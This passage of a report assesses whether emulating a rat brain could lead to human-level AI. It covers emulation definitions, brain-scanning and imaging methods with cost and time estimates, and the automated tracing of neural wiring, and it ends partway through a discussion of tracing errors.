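# Simulating a rat brain as a route to human-level AI: whole-brain emulation and its feasibility

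## What brain emulation is and why the rat comes into it

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology in which researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to build a computer model that reproduces its behaviour by reproducing its internal processes. Nobody has yet built a model that is biologically accurate throughout, even for a worm. Many neuroscientists want an emulation so they can experiment on it freely. Others see it as a path to human-level AI, meaning software that can do the range of intellectual work people can do. One version of that path begins with a small mammal such as a rat. Its supporters reason that if a rat's brain can run on a computer, then emulating a human brain is a bigger job of the same kind, or at least that modellers will have learned from the rat how to build something as capable as a human brain.

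Brain emulation is attractive partly because modellers might not need to understand intelligence to copy it. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued that an emulation needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Explaining why a given patch of brain is organised as it is is a separate task. They conceded that some understanding is needed to decide which parts are relevant and to check whether the result works.

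### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A rat's brain contains about 330 million cells, of which about 200 million are neurons, the cells that do most of the brain's signalling. Most neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. A spike travels along the neuron's axon, a long thin fibre, to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it usually releases a chemical that raises or lowers the next cell's voltage. When the combined effect of many synapses raises a cell's voltage past a threshold, that cell fires its own spike. Spikes are fairly rare. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) cites recordings from rats in which populations of neurons averaged 1.5 to 4 spikes per second, though individual cells ranged from 0.15 to 16.

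A connectome is a map of every neuron in a brain or region and the synapses between them. The number of synapses makes it hard to draw. In one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex (part of the brain's outer layer), software has found about 523 million synapses and roughly 120,000 neurons, or more than 4,000 synapses per neuron. Even a finished connectome does not show the signals passing between neurons.

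### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine can run another machine's software by reproducing its low-level functions. A simulation, in their usage, mimics a system's outward results; an emulation mimics the internal causes that produce them. They also put this formally. Take a system with an internal state x, which changes step by step under inputs I according to a rule f, and which produces outputs O through a second rule g:

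x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A model of that system has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. It simulates the system if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a closely matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the system only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. If F differs from f beyond such a relabelling, the model is still a simulation, even if G makes its outputs match.

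A strict reading of this definition would exclude brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so small errors in the starting state grow until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated rat would then have to behave as the original rat might have, without reproducing exactly what it did.

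Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and add that the match holds "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Their example is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, because the diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would find the memory or report that there was none. Similarly, a program trained on video of rats might move convincingly like a rat and still fail in the first situation that the videos did not cover.

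Most neuroscientists use "simulation" more loosely, for any computer model of all or part of a brain, whether or not the causal processes inside it match the brain's. This report uses the word that way from here on.

### How much of the brain, and in how much detail

The definition leaves open how much biological detail a model needs to count as an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven dimensions. One is connectivity, which ranges from random wiring, through wiring based on statistical rules, to a complete connectome with verified synapses. Another is the realism of single neurons. The least realistic are the simple units of artificial neural networks. Next come point neurons, which have no spatial structure and are described by an equation or two. The most realistic are multi-compartment neurons, which split each cell into connected segments with their own electrical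 states. The other five dimensions are the share of the brain's neurons in the model, the variety of cell types, the time resolution, plasticity (changes in synapses and wiring, including those that underlie learning) and neuromodulation (the action of chemicals such as dopamine that alter the way many neurons respond).

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls the lowest acceptable combination a "minimal brain emulation". According to the project's website, such a model must include approximately all neurons, follow an accurate connectome down to the synapse, represent different cell types, use at least point neurons and run at the timescale of spikes. The list does not include plasticity or neuromodulation, so a model that never learns could qualify.

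The two documents define "approximately all" differently. In the report, a model counts as whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, but only about 8.6 million are in the neocortex, the part of the cortex most involved in perception and flexible behaviour. A modeller could therefore leave out four-fifths of the neocortex's neurons and still meet the 90% threshold. The website's version is better because it requires 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, and the neocortex takes up a larger share of the volume than of the neurons.

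A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate, and how faithfully it predicts the real brain is measured separately. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Maximilian Schons, the physician who led the report, also uses a stricter standard for a "biologically faithful" emulation, which requires multi-compartment neurons, full growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators, non-neural cells and a virtual body. A standard closer to this one seems right for a rat. Rats learn constantly, so a model that couldn't learn would be a poor model of a rat and an even worse starting point for human-level AI.

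The 2008 roadmap ranks ways of modelling the brain by detail, using eleven levels that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Level 1 is classic AI, with no neurons. Level 2 treats whole brain regions as connected modules, and level 3 tracks the average activity of groups of neurons. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons whose synapses have changing states. Level 5 adds ion channels (the pores that let electric charge in and out of a cell), currents and voltages, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Level 7 adds proteins and gene expression, level 8 adds the states of protein complexes, and level 9 adds their positions. Level 10 follows single molecules, and level 11 is quantum mechanics.

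Sandberg and Bostrom polled the workshop informally, and the consensus was levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might do. Two others suspected that the first emulations would need some elements from levels 8 and 9, even if mature ones could manage with levels 4 and 5. For levels 4 to 6, the participants thought a scan would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). These are the opinions of a small group of experts, some of them philosophers, and no experiment has since settled the matter. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of detail among the field's central unsolved questions. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, argue that defined tests should guide the choice.

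A coarse brain model takes little computing power to run, but building it requires understanding what each brain region computes, which nobody does. A very fine model rests on well-understood physics but needs impossible amounts of data and computing power. Emulation is practical only if, at some level in between, the larger-scale behaviour stops depending on the finer details, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Computers meet this condition because software runs the same whatever the exact currents in the chips, whereas predicting the large-scale flow of a turbulent fluid requires modelling its small eddies too. Brains may not meet this condition, since stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it senses. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

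### The three tasks

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into three tasks. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal. They then kill the animal and map the brain's structure by preserving the brain, cutting it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and imaging every section. Finally, they build a model from both kinds of data, run it, and ideally connect it to a real or simulated body.

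The 2008 roadmap listed a different three: scanning the brain, interpreting the scan, and running the model. It did not list recording from living animals separately. Recording has since become its own item because researchers are less hopeful about how much they can learn from dead tissue. The wiring alone doesn't determine many of a model's settings, such as how excitable each neuron is, and recordings of activity help to set them. Modellers then need other recordings, not used to fit the model, to check whether it is right.

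### The rat route in four premises

The argument from a rat to human-level AI needs four things to be true:

1. Researchers can scan a rat's brain and build a working model from it.
2. The model would behave like a rat.
3. The method, or the lessons learned from it, would carry over to humans.
4. The result would be human-level AI, and it would arrive soon enough to matter.

The following sections test these premises. The first is mostly about engineering, and money and better machines could make it true. The second depends on biology. It requires what the roadmap calls a "species generic" emulation, which has the full range of the species' typical behaviour and its full capacity to learn, but need not be a copy of any particular rat.

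The third premise contains two different claims. The first is that the method carries over, so a human emulation is a larger version of the same project and the modellers don't need to know much about why brains are intelligent. The second is that the lessons carry over, so researchers can extract principles from the rat and build an AI on them without ever scanning a person. This second claim requires the understanding that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it entirely possible to know every component of a brain and how the components interact without seeing how they produce intelligence. But the lessons might come from a model that falls well short of a whole rat brain, so this version of the route could work even if the second premise is partly false.

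The fourth premise includes the phrase "soon enough to matter" because other kinds of AI keep improving in the meantime. According to Schons, language models already surpass humans in many cognitive tasks. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, examines whether emulations could help reduce the risks of the first artificial general intelligence. That would also depend on which technology arrives first.

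### From worm to human, and from rat to mouse

| Adult animal, except where stated | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 (whole body) |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | 0.08 |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 |
| Rat | about 200 million | about 2,000 |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million |

All rows except the rat's follow Zanichelli and colleagues, who did not cover the rat. The rat's neuron count comes from a method that turns the brain into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counts those belonging to neurons. Bandeira, Lent and Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *Changing numbers of neuronal and non-neuronal cells underlie postnatal brain growth*, used the same method on 53 rats of different ages. Age matters because a rat's brain grows more than sixfold in mass between birth and adulthood.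 The rat's brain volume is a rounder figure, estimated from an adult brain's weight of about 2 grams, since brain tissue is only slightly denser than water.

A brain's volume determines how much tissue researchers have to cut and image, while the number of neurons has more effect on the tracing and computing. By these figures, a rat has about three times as many neurons as a mouse and between four and five times the brain volume. A human has about 430 times as many neurons as a rat. Almost 70% of the rat's neurons are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, so the rest of the brain has a little over 60 million.

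Most of the evidence on mammals nevertheless comes from mice. The rat was long the preferred rodent for studying how neurons produce behaviour, and its larger brain is still easier to operate on, but mice were easier to alter genetically. Ellenbroek and Youn (2016), in *Rodent models in neuroscience research*, put the mouse's share of rodent neuroscience at about 20% in the 1970s and 1980s and around 50% in recent years. They link the shift to the first "knockout" mouse of 1987, an animal in which researchers had disabled a chosen gene. Similar techniques let researchers breed mice in which only one type of neuron responds to light or glows when active. Light also reaches a larger part of the mouse's smaller brain. *Mice and rats achieve similar levels of performance in an adaptive decision-making task* adds that mice cost less to house and their tissue takes less time to process. Genetic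 tools for rats now exist, but those for mice have been in development for much longer, and a single repository holds thousands of altered mouse strains.

People planning brain emulations have also turned to the mouse. Schons recounts in *Building Brains on a Computer* that when the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, worked out in 2023 what it would take to map a mammal's connectome, it chose the mouse. The list of possible projects in *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) includes a first mouse connectome and a mouse emulation, but no rat projects. Even the Blue Brain Project, which modelled part of the rat's cortex, filled some gaps in its rat data with measurements from mice.

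How much this substitution matters depends on the premise. Multiplying the mouse figure by three or by four and a half is good enough to estimate the sections, storage or microscopes that a rat would need. Mouse data are a less reliable guide to rat behaviour. The two lineages split some 15 to 20 million years ago, and Ellenbroek and Youn argue that rats are not simply "big mice". They cite a comparison of neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, in which 4,713 of 10,833 genes differed in activity between a rat and a mouse, compared with 54 between two strains of mice. New neurons in the adult rat's hippocampus also mature about two weeks earlier than those in the mouse's, and are ten times more likely to become active during learning. A model that combined rat wiring with mouse settings could therefore go wrong in how it learns, which is the ability the second premise most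 depends on.

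## Cutting and imaging a brain

To emulate a rat, researchers first need an image of its brain in which they can see every synapse and trace every axon. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap across a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, specialists usually ask for voxels (the smallest cubes of a three-dimensional image) 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. Ordinary light microscopes blur together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart, so nearly all of this work has relied on electron microscopes. Nobody has scanned a mammal's whole brain at this resolution. The best-known scans of mammal tissue cover about one cubic millimetre each, and a rat's brain is some 2,000 times larger.

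### Fixing, staining and embedding

Researchers first deeply anaesthetise a living animal and pump a fixative through its heart, so that the blood vessels carry it throughout the brain. The mouse recipe in *Improved conductive carbon nanotube tape using natural cellulose fibrils for array tomography* uses paraformaldehyde and glutaraldehyde, which hold proteins in place by linking them together.

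Fixed brain tissue is nearly invisible to an electron microscope because it consists mostly of light elements, so the next step is to add contrast with heavy metals. In the same recipe, researchers soak the tissue in osmium, which collects in cell membranes, and then in a compound that lets a second dose of osmium stick to the first. They then soak it in uranium overnight, followed by lead. *Development of protocols for the first serial block-face scanning electron microscopy*, a study of bone, explains that the metals also help the tissue conduct electricity, so less charge from the beam builds up and spoils the image. Finally, researchers remove the water with increasingly strong acetone baths and replace the acetone with liquid resin, which hardens into a block firm enough to slice.

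En bloc staining works well on small pieces of tissue, but *Fast Homogeneous En Bloc Staining of Large Tissue Samples* describes how the stain weakens with depth in large ones. For years the technique worked only on samples up to 100 or 200 micrometres thick, and later protocols reached about a millimetre. Song, Feng and Helmstaedter (2023) then published a method for whole mouse brains in *High-contrast en bloc staining of mouse whole-brain and human brain samples*. They say that staining a whole mouse brain requires even staining across samples 5 to 10 millimetres on a side.

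A rat's brain is harder to stain than a mouse's because it is larger. A cube with the volume of a mouse's brain would be about 8 millimetres on a side, and one with the volume of a rat's would be about 12.6. The time chemicals take to diffuse through tissue grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the rat's brain would take about two and a half times as long to stain, and its outer layers would sit in the chemicals for that whole time. Researchers could avoid this by cutting the brain into slabs about a millimetre thick and staining each one separately. They would then have to match up the axons across every cut, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that smooth cuts get harder to make as brains get bigger.

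### Ways to cut and image the block

Electrons penetrate only a few hundred nanometres into tissue, so an electron microscope can't image the inside of a block of brain tissue. Researchers have to expose the block one thin layer at a time.

One way to image a brain is to shave off sections with a diamond knife and keep them on a long tape, which a machine feeds through as it collects them, for an electron microscope to image later. In a transmission microscope, the beam passes through the section, so the tape must let electrons through. With GridTape, a tape designed for this, a machine can collect more than 4,000 sections a day, each about one square millimetre in area. In a scanning microscope, the beam sweeps over the surface and detectors pick up the electrons that come back, so sections can also sit on a solid wafer. Because the sections survive, researchers can stain them again or re-image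 a blurry patch.

The knife can also work inside a scanning microscope. The microscope images the face of the block, the knife shaves off a layer, and the microscope images the fresh surface. The shavings are discarded, so a bad image cannot be retaken, but there are no loose sections to fold or lose.

An ion beam can replace the knife, milling away as little as 5 nanometres at a time, so the images are as sharp in depth as from side to side. Over hundreds of micrometres, though, the milled surface becomes uneven and needs flattening, so researchers first slice large samples into slabs with a heated knife. A newer version aims a beam of gas clusters straight at the surface, which should keep the milling even over a much wider area.

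| Method | Layer thickness | Resolution | Speed | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections on tape or grid, transmission microscope | 30–100 nm | About 4 nm sideways; depth limited by thickness | 0.03–0.3 mm³ a month per microscope | Lost, folded or warped sections |
| Sections on tape or wafer, scanning microscope | 30–50 nm | About 4 nm sideways; depth limited by thickness | About 0.1 mm³ a month with 61 beams | Lost, folded or warped sections |
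| Knife inside the microscope | 25–100 nm | Coarser in depth than an ion beam | Faster than an ion beam over wide areas | No second attempt at a bad image |
| Ion beam | 5–20 nm | Equal in all directions | Slow over large volumes | Uneven milling |

Multi-beam scanning speeds up imaging, however researchers cut the tissue. The microscope splits its electron beam into 61 or, in the latest models, 91 smaller beams that scan neighbouring patches at once. A 91-beam machine can record up to 3.6 billion voxels per second in bursts. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it averages only 100 to 200 million per second over a year, because imaging stops for sample changes and maintenance.

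Lost sections are the most worrying failure for a brain-sized project. A one-millimetre axon running straight through the stack crosses about 33,000 sections, each 30 nanometres thick. If one section in a thousand went missing, that axon would have about 33 gaps. Losing a single section may do little harm, since an axon 50 nanometres wide can't shift far sideways in 30 nanometres. If five sections in a row are missing, the axon may reappear well to one side, next to dozens of others that look the same.

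### Aligning the images

A microscope photographs each section as a mosaic of small tiles. Software stitches the tiles together and then stacks the sections in order, correcting for any rotation, stretching or wrinkling. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that the neuroscientist Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images of a single fruit fly's brain. An alignment error as wide as a thin axon can join that axon to its neighbour in the wiring map. The National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke's grant summary *X-ray nanotomography for scalable connectomics* attributes much of the cost of proofreading, the correction of tracing errors, to the boundaries between physical sections.

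### The arithmetic for a rat and a mouse

The calculations below use a volume of 2,000 cubic millimetres for a rat's brain and 500 for a mouse's. Most published calculations also use 500 for the mouse, a round figure slightly above the measured volume.

The number of sections in a given volume depends on their area as well as their thickness. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, cut a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex into more than 25,000 sections, according to Lab Manager. Harvard Gazette's *Want to speed brain research?* (2026) gives a little over 5,000 for a human sample of about the same volume. The human sections were about as thin, but each covered several times the area.

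With sections of one square millimetre, the sum for a rat is:

2,000 mm³ ÷ (1 mm² × 0.00003 mm) ≈ 67 million sections

One machine cutting 4,000 sections a day would need about 46 years to section a rat's brain. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) cites machines that reliably cut sections measuring 3 by 3 millimetres. Sections of that size would reduce the number needed to about 7.4 million and the time to about five years, if the daily rate held up. A few such machines could finish in a year or two, so cutting probably wouldn't be the main bottleneck. Keeping 7.4 million sections in order and undamaged could still be very hard.

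The number of voxels follows from their size. A cube 10 nanometres on a side has a volume of 10⁻¹⁵ mm³, so:

2,000 mm³ ÷ 10⁻¹⁵ mm³ = 2 × 10¹⁸ voxels

At two bytes per voxel, the raw images of a rat's brain would take up 4 exabytes, or 4 billion gigabytes.

A microscope-year is the volume of imaging that one microscope completes in a year of continuous running. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so at 200 million voxels per second:

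2 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (2 × 10⁸ × 3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 317 microscope-years

At 100 million voxels per second the answer doubles to about 634.

| | Mouse | Rat |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed volume | 500 mm³ | 2,000 mm³ |
| Sections at 30 nm, 1 mm² each | 17 million | 67 million |
| Sections at 30 nm, 9 mm² each | 1.9 million | 7.4 million |
| Voxels at 10 nm | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Data at 2 bytes per voxel | 1 exabyte | 4 exabytes |
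| Microscope-years at 200 million voxels per second | 79 | 317 |
| Microscope-years at 100 million voxels per second | 158 | 634 |

The mouse figures agree with those of Zanichelli and colleagues, who calculate that twenty 91-beam microscopes would need about four years at the higher speed. Those twenty would need 16 years for a rat. Elsewhere they estimate that scanning a mouse's brain in five years would take 40 to 50 microscopes, or 200 to 250 microscope-years, which suggests that even 158 microscopes may be too few.

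Past scans can be used to check these numbers. The volumes and voxel sizes in the table below come from Collins and colleagues, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| Microscope | Voxel size (nm) | Volume per month | Voxels per second | Microscope-years, mouse | Microscope-years, rat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified transmission microscope | 4 × 4 × 40 | 0.028 mm³ | about 17 million | 1,500 | 6,000 |
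| 61-beam scanning microscope | 4 × 4 × 33 | 0.095 mm³ | about 70 million | 440 | 1,750 |
| Beam-deflecting transmission microscope (projected) | 3.6 × 3.6 × 45 | 0.3 mm³ | about 200 million | 140 | 560 |

The 61-beam microscope took 326 days to scan the Harvard team's human sample, which was slower than even the lower planning speed. Its voxels had about half the volume of a 10-nanometre cube, so it had to record nearly twice as many for the same volume of tissue. The third microscope is faster because it steers its beam across nine tiles before the sample has to move. Its builders expect it to run 65% of the time, which would raise the figure for a rat brain from 560 to about 810 microscope-years. It costs about $500,000 and the 61-beam machine about $4 million, so the third microscope looks like the better buy for a rat brain.

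The estimate of the amount of data is just as sensitive to assumptions. Collins and colleagues assume 18-nanometre cubic voxels of one byte each, giving 86 petabytes for a mouse (a petabyte is a thousandth of an exabyte) and about 343 for a rat, a twelfth of the total above. By comparison, the eight public archives of the BRAIN Initiative, a US neuroscience programme, together hold nearly 14 petabytes, according to NIMH's *BRAIN Initiative* page on data archives. One compression method shrinks electron-microscope images by up to 128 times without making neurons harder to trace, and at that rate 4 exabytes would become about 31 petabytes. A project with enough money for hundreds of microscopes could afford that much storage.

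### Swelling the tissue instead

Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue so that its details become visible under a light microscope. Researchers attach chemical anchors to the proteins in fixed tissue, then soak the tissue in the ingredients of a water-absorbing gel and let the gel set throughout it. Heat and chemicals loosen the tissue so that it no longer holds together on its own. When the researchers add water, the gel swells and carries the anchored proteins apart, ideally by the same factor in every direction. After 16-fold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, which is far enough for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them.

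Until recently nobody had used this to trace every cell in a piece of brain. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) did so in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, using a method they call LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics). It uses three gels. The first swells the tissue about fourfold, the second doesn't swell but keeps the first from shrinking back, and the third expands everything again, to about 16 times the original length. A fluorescent dye then stains nearly all the proteins, so the whole tissue shows up and not just a few chosen cells.

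LICONN's resolution is about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth, measured at the tissue's original size. The team imaged a slab of mouse cortex measuring 396 by 109 by 22 micrometres, just under a million cubic micrometres, in 6.5 hours. To test whether the images were good enough for tracing, two people followed 37 stretches of axon, totalling 0.88 millimetres, without seeing a separate marker that revealed the true paths. They took only one wrong turn, which is encouraging, but a single axon in a rat's brain can be centimetres long.

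LICONN's speed works out as follows. A year contains 8,766 hours, enough for about 1,350 runs of 6.5 hours. Each run covers 0.00095 mm³, so one microscope would image about 1.28 mm³ a year:

2,000 mm³ ÷ 1.28 mm³ per year ≈ 1,560 microscope-years

The figure for a mouse is about 390. Volume per month is a fairer way to compare methods than voxels per second, the usual measure, because voxels differ in size. LICONN images only 17 million voxels per second, but its voxels are more than four times as large as those in the Harvard scan. As a result, LICONN's standard light microscope covered tissue slightly faster than the $4 million machine with 61 electron beams.

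Faster light microscopes already exist. *Expansion-assisted selective plane illumination microscopy for nanoscale imaging of centimeter-scale tissues* describes one, ExA-SPIM, which lights up a thin sheet of tissue and photographs the whole sheet at once, recording up to 946 million voxels per second. It can image an entire mouse brain, expanded threefold, in 24 hours for each colour of dye, and it costs $175,000 to $250,000. But with fourfold expansion it resolves only 375 nanometres sideways and 750 in depth, which is enough to follow a few labelled neurons across the brain but far too coarse to separate every axon from its neighbours. Collins and colleagues calculate that even 24-fold expansion would leave its voxels about 42 nanometres wide and 104 deep, which is probably still too large. Engineers are developing a sharper lens for the microscope.

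A more promising candidate images the top layer of the gel and then dissolves that layer with ultraviolet light to reach the next. Its developers scanned a mouse's olfactory bulb (a structure that processes smells) in ten days, at twofold expansion. They could reconstruct axons, but not all the synapses or all the dendrites (the branches on which neurons receive most of their synapses). Collins and colleagues estimate that the same microscope could image a mouse's brain in 4.7 microscope-years if it worked equally well on tissue expanded 4.5-fold. A rat's brain would then take about 19 microscope-years, a seventeenth of the most optimistic figure for electron microscopes. Nobody has yet combined this imaging method with 4.5-fold expansion, so these figures are estimates of what might be possible and aren't yet a sound basis for planning a project.

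Handling the gel is the other obstacle. At 16-fold expansion, a rat's brain would swell from 2 millilitres to about 8 litres, too big for any of these microscopes to image in one piece. Researchers have no reliable way to cut it before or after it swells. Resin that holds the tissue steady for a knife could stop it from expanding later, and the swollen gel is too elastic for clean cuts. Gels can also stretch unevenly over long distances, which would make it harder to fit the pieces back together. LICONN's speed won't help much with a rat brain unless 16-fold expansion works on larger pieces of tissue. HigherGov's *Brain Connects* listing describes a $4.3 million US grant to the Allen Institute that will fund, among other things, tests of this on pieces larger than a cubic millimetre.

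### X-rays

X-rays pass through tissue that would stop electrons, so researchers could image a block several millimetres thick without cutting it into thin sections. They rotate the sample in the beam and image it from many angles, and a computer reconstructs the interior, as in a hospital CT scan. This would prevent most of the section losses and remove much of the work of aligning images.

Two X-ray methods come close to the detail that a wiring map needs. Holographic tomography reconstructs the structure from the interference patterns that X-rays form after passing through the sample. By 2020 it had resolved details smaller than 100 nanometres in blocks of up to 300 by 200 by 1,000 micrometres. A rat's brain would fill more than 33,000 such blocks. Ptychography moves a narrow beam across the sample in overlapping steps and computes an image from the way the X-rays scatter at each step.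 In 2023 a team used it to reach a resolution below 40 nanometres, enough to see individual synapses. The team had to freeze the sample and embed it in special resins because the X-rays damage the tissue.

Both methods need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces extremely bright X-rays. Few exist, and far more researchers apply for time than they can serve. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant cites an estimate that a synchrotron could scan a human brain in about a year. At that speed, a rat brain would take about 15 hours. Zanichelli and colleagues call simulations of faster scanning encouraging but say that detectors must improve significantly before anyone can image a whole mammal brain this way. X-rays could eventually make every other method obsolete, but so far they have the weakest record on large volumes.

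### Seeing molecules

A modeller needs to know each synapse's type as well as its location. In electron microscope images, researchers can often tell from a synapse's shape whether it is excitatory (makes the next cell more likely to fire) or inhibitory, but they can't see which receptor molecules it contains. They also tend to miss gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells and only about 2 nanometres wide. Researchers can label particular molecules in sections on tape or wafers, but doing this for every section of a rat's brain would be a huge job.

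Expansion microscopy is much better here, since antibodies carrying coloured dyes can mark chosen proteins in the same tissue that researchers are tracing. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled a receptor for the neurotransmitter glutamate, a type of calcium channel, a protein found in gap junctions, and proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses. Another group marked more than 20 proteins in one mouse specimen by staining it repeatedly.

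However, each round of staining requires another round of imaging. Ten rounds at full resolution would raise LICONN's imaging time for a rat from 1,560 microscope-years to about 15,600. Tavakoli and colleagues partly avoided the extra imaging by training a neural network to predict where two synaptic proteins lie from the shape of the tissue alone. The network located excitatory synapses accurately, but they did not try it on inhibitory ones, whose shapes are less distinctive.

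Of the imaging methods, X-rays reveal the least about molecules. A participant in the LessWrong discussion explains that chemists have many dyes that glow in different colours of visible light but few atoms that could serve as distinct X-ray labels. The same participant put the chance that membrane proteins will be an obstacle to emulation at about 70%. If they are, X-ray imaging, the fastest way to scan a rat's brain, would miss information that the model needs.

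### Imaging capacity in 2026

Only a handful of laboratories own several fast electron microscopes, and their biggest projects cover much less tissue than a rat brain. The Allen Institute is using two 91-beam machines to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain over five years. At 200 million voxels per second, those two machines would take about 160 years to image a whole rat brain. A Harvard-led team is also working towards imaging 10 cubic millimetres, in the mouse hippocampus, although cuts at the US National Institutes of Health appear to have affected its funding in 2025. The project's grant summary on HigherGov describes the work as a test of whether the method could scale to a whole mouse brain, which is 50 times larger.

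Cheaper microscopes may add capacity sooner than new multi-beam ones. Many universities own single-beam scanning electron microscopes, which are normally too slow for this work. In January 2026 the Harvard Gazette reported on SmartEM, software that steers the beam to spend most of its time on important details and record other areas in less detail. The researchers say it makes scanning seven times faster. One of them, the physicist Aravinthan Samuel, expects that with further improvements a single-beam microscope could match a very expensive one. This method suits a wiring map, but an emulation might need something from the areas recorded in less detail. Researchers would then have to scan those sections again, if they had kept them.

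The newest US investment will instead build a facility that scientists across the country can use. In September 2026, the University of Vermont's *UVM Launches $19 Million National Observatory to Unlock Secrets of Neurobiology* announced the five-year project, funded by the National Science Foundation. Bock, who leads it, plans to combine fast electron microscopes in Vermont with sample preparation and computing in California. According to UC San Diego, about $15.7 million will pay for equipment and staff in Vermont and $3.3 million for the use of shared facilities in San Diego. One of the observatory's four pilot projects will study connections in the mouse hippocampus.

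The observatory will make this kind of imaging available to many more laboratories, but it won't bring a scan of a rat's brain much closer. The Transmitter reports that Bock wants to run smaller projects that compare samples instead of another "Mount Everest" connectome. The observatory's team expects to produce millions of gigabytes of data, whereas the raw images of one rat's brain would take up about 4 billion gigabytes.

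## Tracing the wiring and correcting errors

A finished brain scan is a stack of grey images in which each neuron appears as thousands of separate outlines. To turn the stack into a connectome, researchers have to work out which outlines belong to the same cell, find the synapses, and record which cells each synapse connects. Doing this by hand for the first worm connectome took 16 years (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026, *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*). A worm has about 300 neurons and a rat about 200 million, so software would have to do nearly all of the tracing for a rat. Until recently, correcting the software's mistakes looked likely to cost far more than the scan.

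### From images to a first draft of the wiring

Aligning the images, known as registration, still fails occasionally. Zanichelli and colleagues report that machine learning has cut misalignments to as few as 0.06% of image pairs. If these are evenly spread, an axon running straight through 30-nanometre sections would cross about 20 misalignments per millimetre.

The next step is segmentation, which divides the aligned volume into separate cells. Many teams use a U-Net, a neural network that shrinks an image in several steps to take in the wider context, then enlarges it to label every voxel. The labels usually mark which voxels lie on a cell membrane, or which neighbouring voxels belong to the same cell. A U-Net needs examples to learn from. For *Automated Synapse Detection Method for Cerebellar Connectomics*, experts reconstructed eight small blocks of mouse cerebellum by hand. After training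 on those blocks, the network segmented a volume of 175 by 122 by 50 micrometres.

A second program groups the labelled voxels into small fragments and joins those that seem to belong together. *Structure and function of axo-axonic inhibition* describes this process for a block of mouse cortex measuring 250 by 140 by 90 micrometres. People still had to edit the joins afterwards.

Flood-filling networks combine the two steps and trace one cell at a time. The network starts from a single voxel inside a neuron and predicts which nearby voxels belong to the same neuron. It then repeats the prediction from the edge of the filled region until the region stops growing. This takes more computation than a U-Net but tends to follow thin axons well. Google Research's *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* made the code public, and Tavakoli and colleagues later used the same kind of network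 on images of their expanded tissue, so the method isn't limited to electron microscopy.

Another network finds the synapses. In electron microscope images, it recognises the dark thickening of the membrane and the cluster of tiny chemical-filled sacs beside it. In expanded tissue, it can detect stained proteins on either side of the gap between the neurons. The software then has to assign each synapse to the right pair of neurons, which is harder. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports scores, in a block of mouse hippocampus, of 0.95 out of 1 for finding excitatory synapses and 0.85 for assigning them to the correct cells.

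### Why rare errors ruin long axons

A split error breaks one neuron into several pieces, and a merge error joins pieces of different neurons. Because axons are so long, either kind of error can spoil most of a connectome even at a low rate per millimetre.

Suppose that software makes r errors per millimetre, scattered at random. The chance that it traces an axon of length L without any error is:

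P = e^(−rL)

With one error per centimetre, r is 0.1 per millimetre, and the results are:

| Length of axon | Expected errors | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 cm | 1 | 37% |
| 5 cm | 5 | 0.7% |
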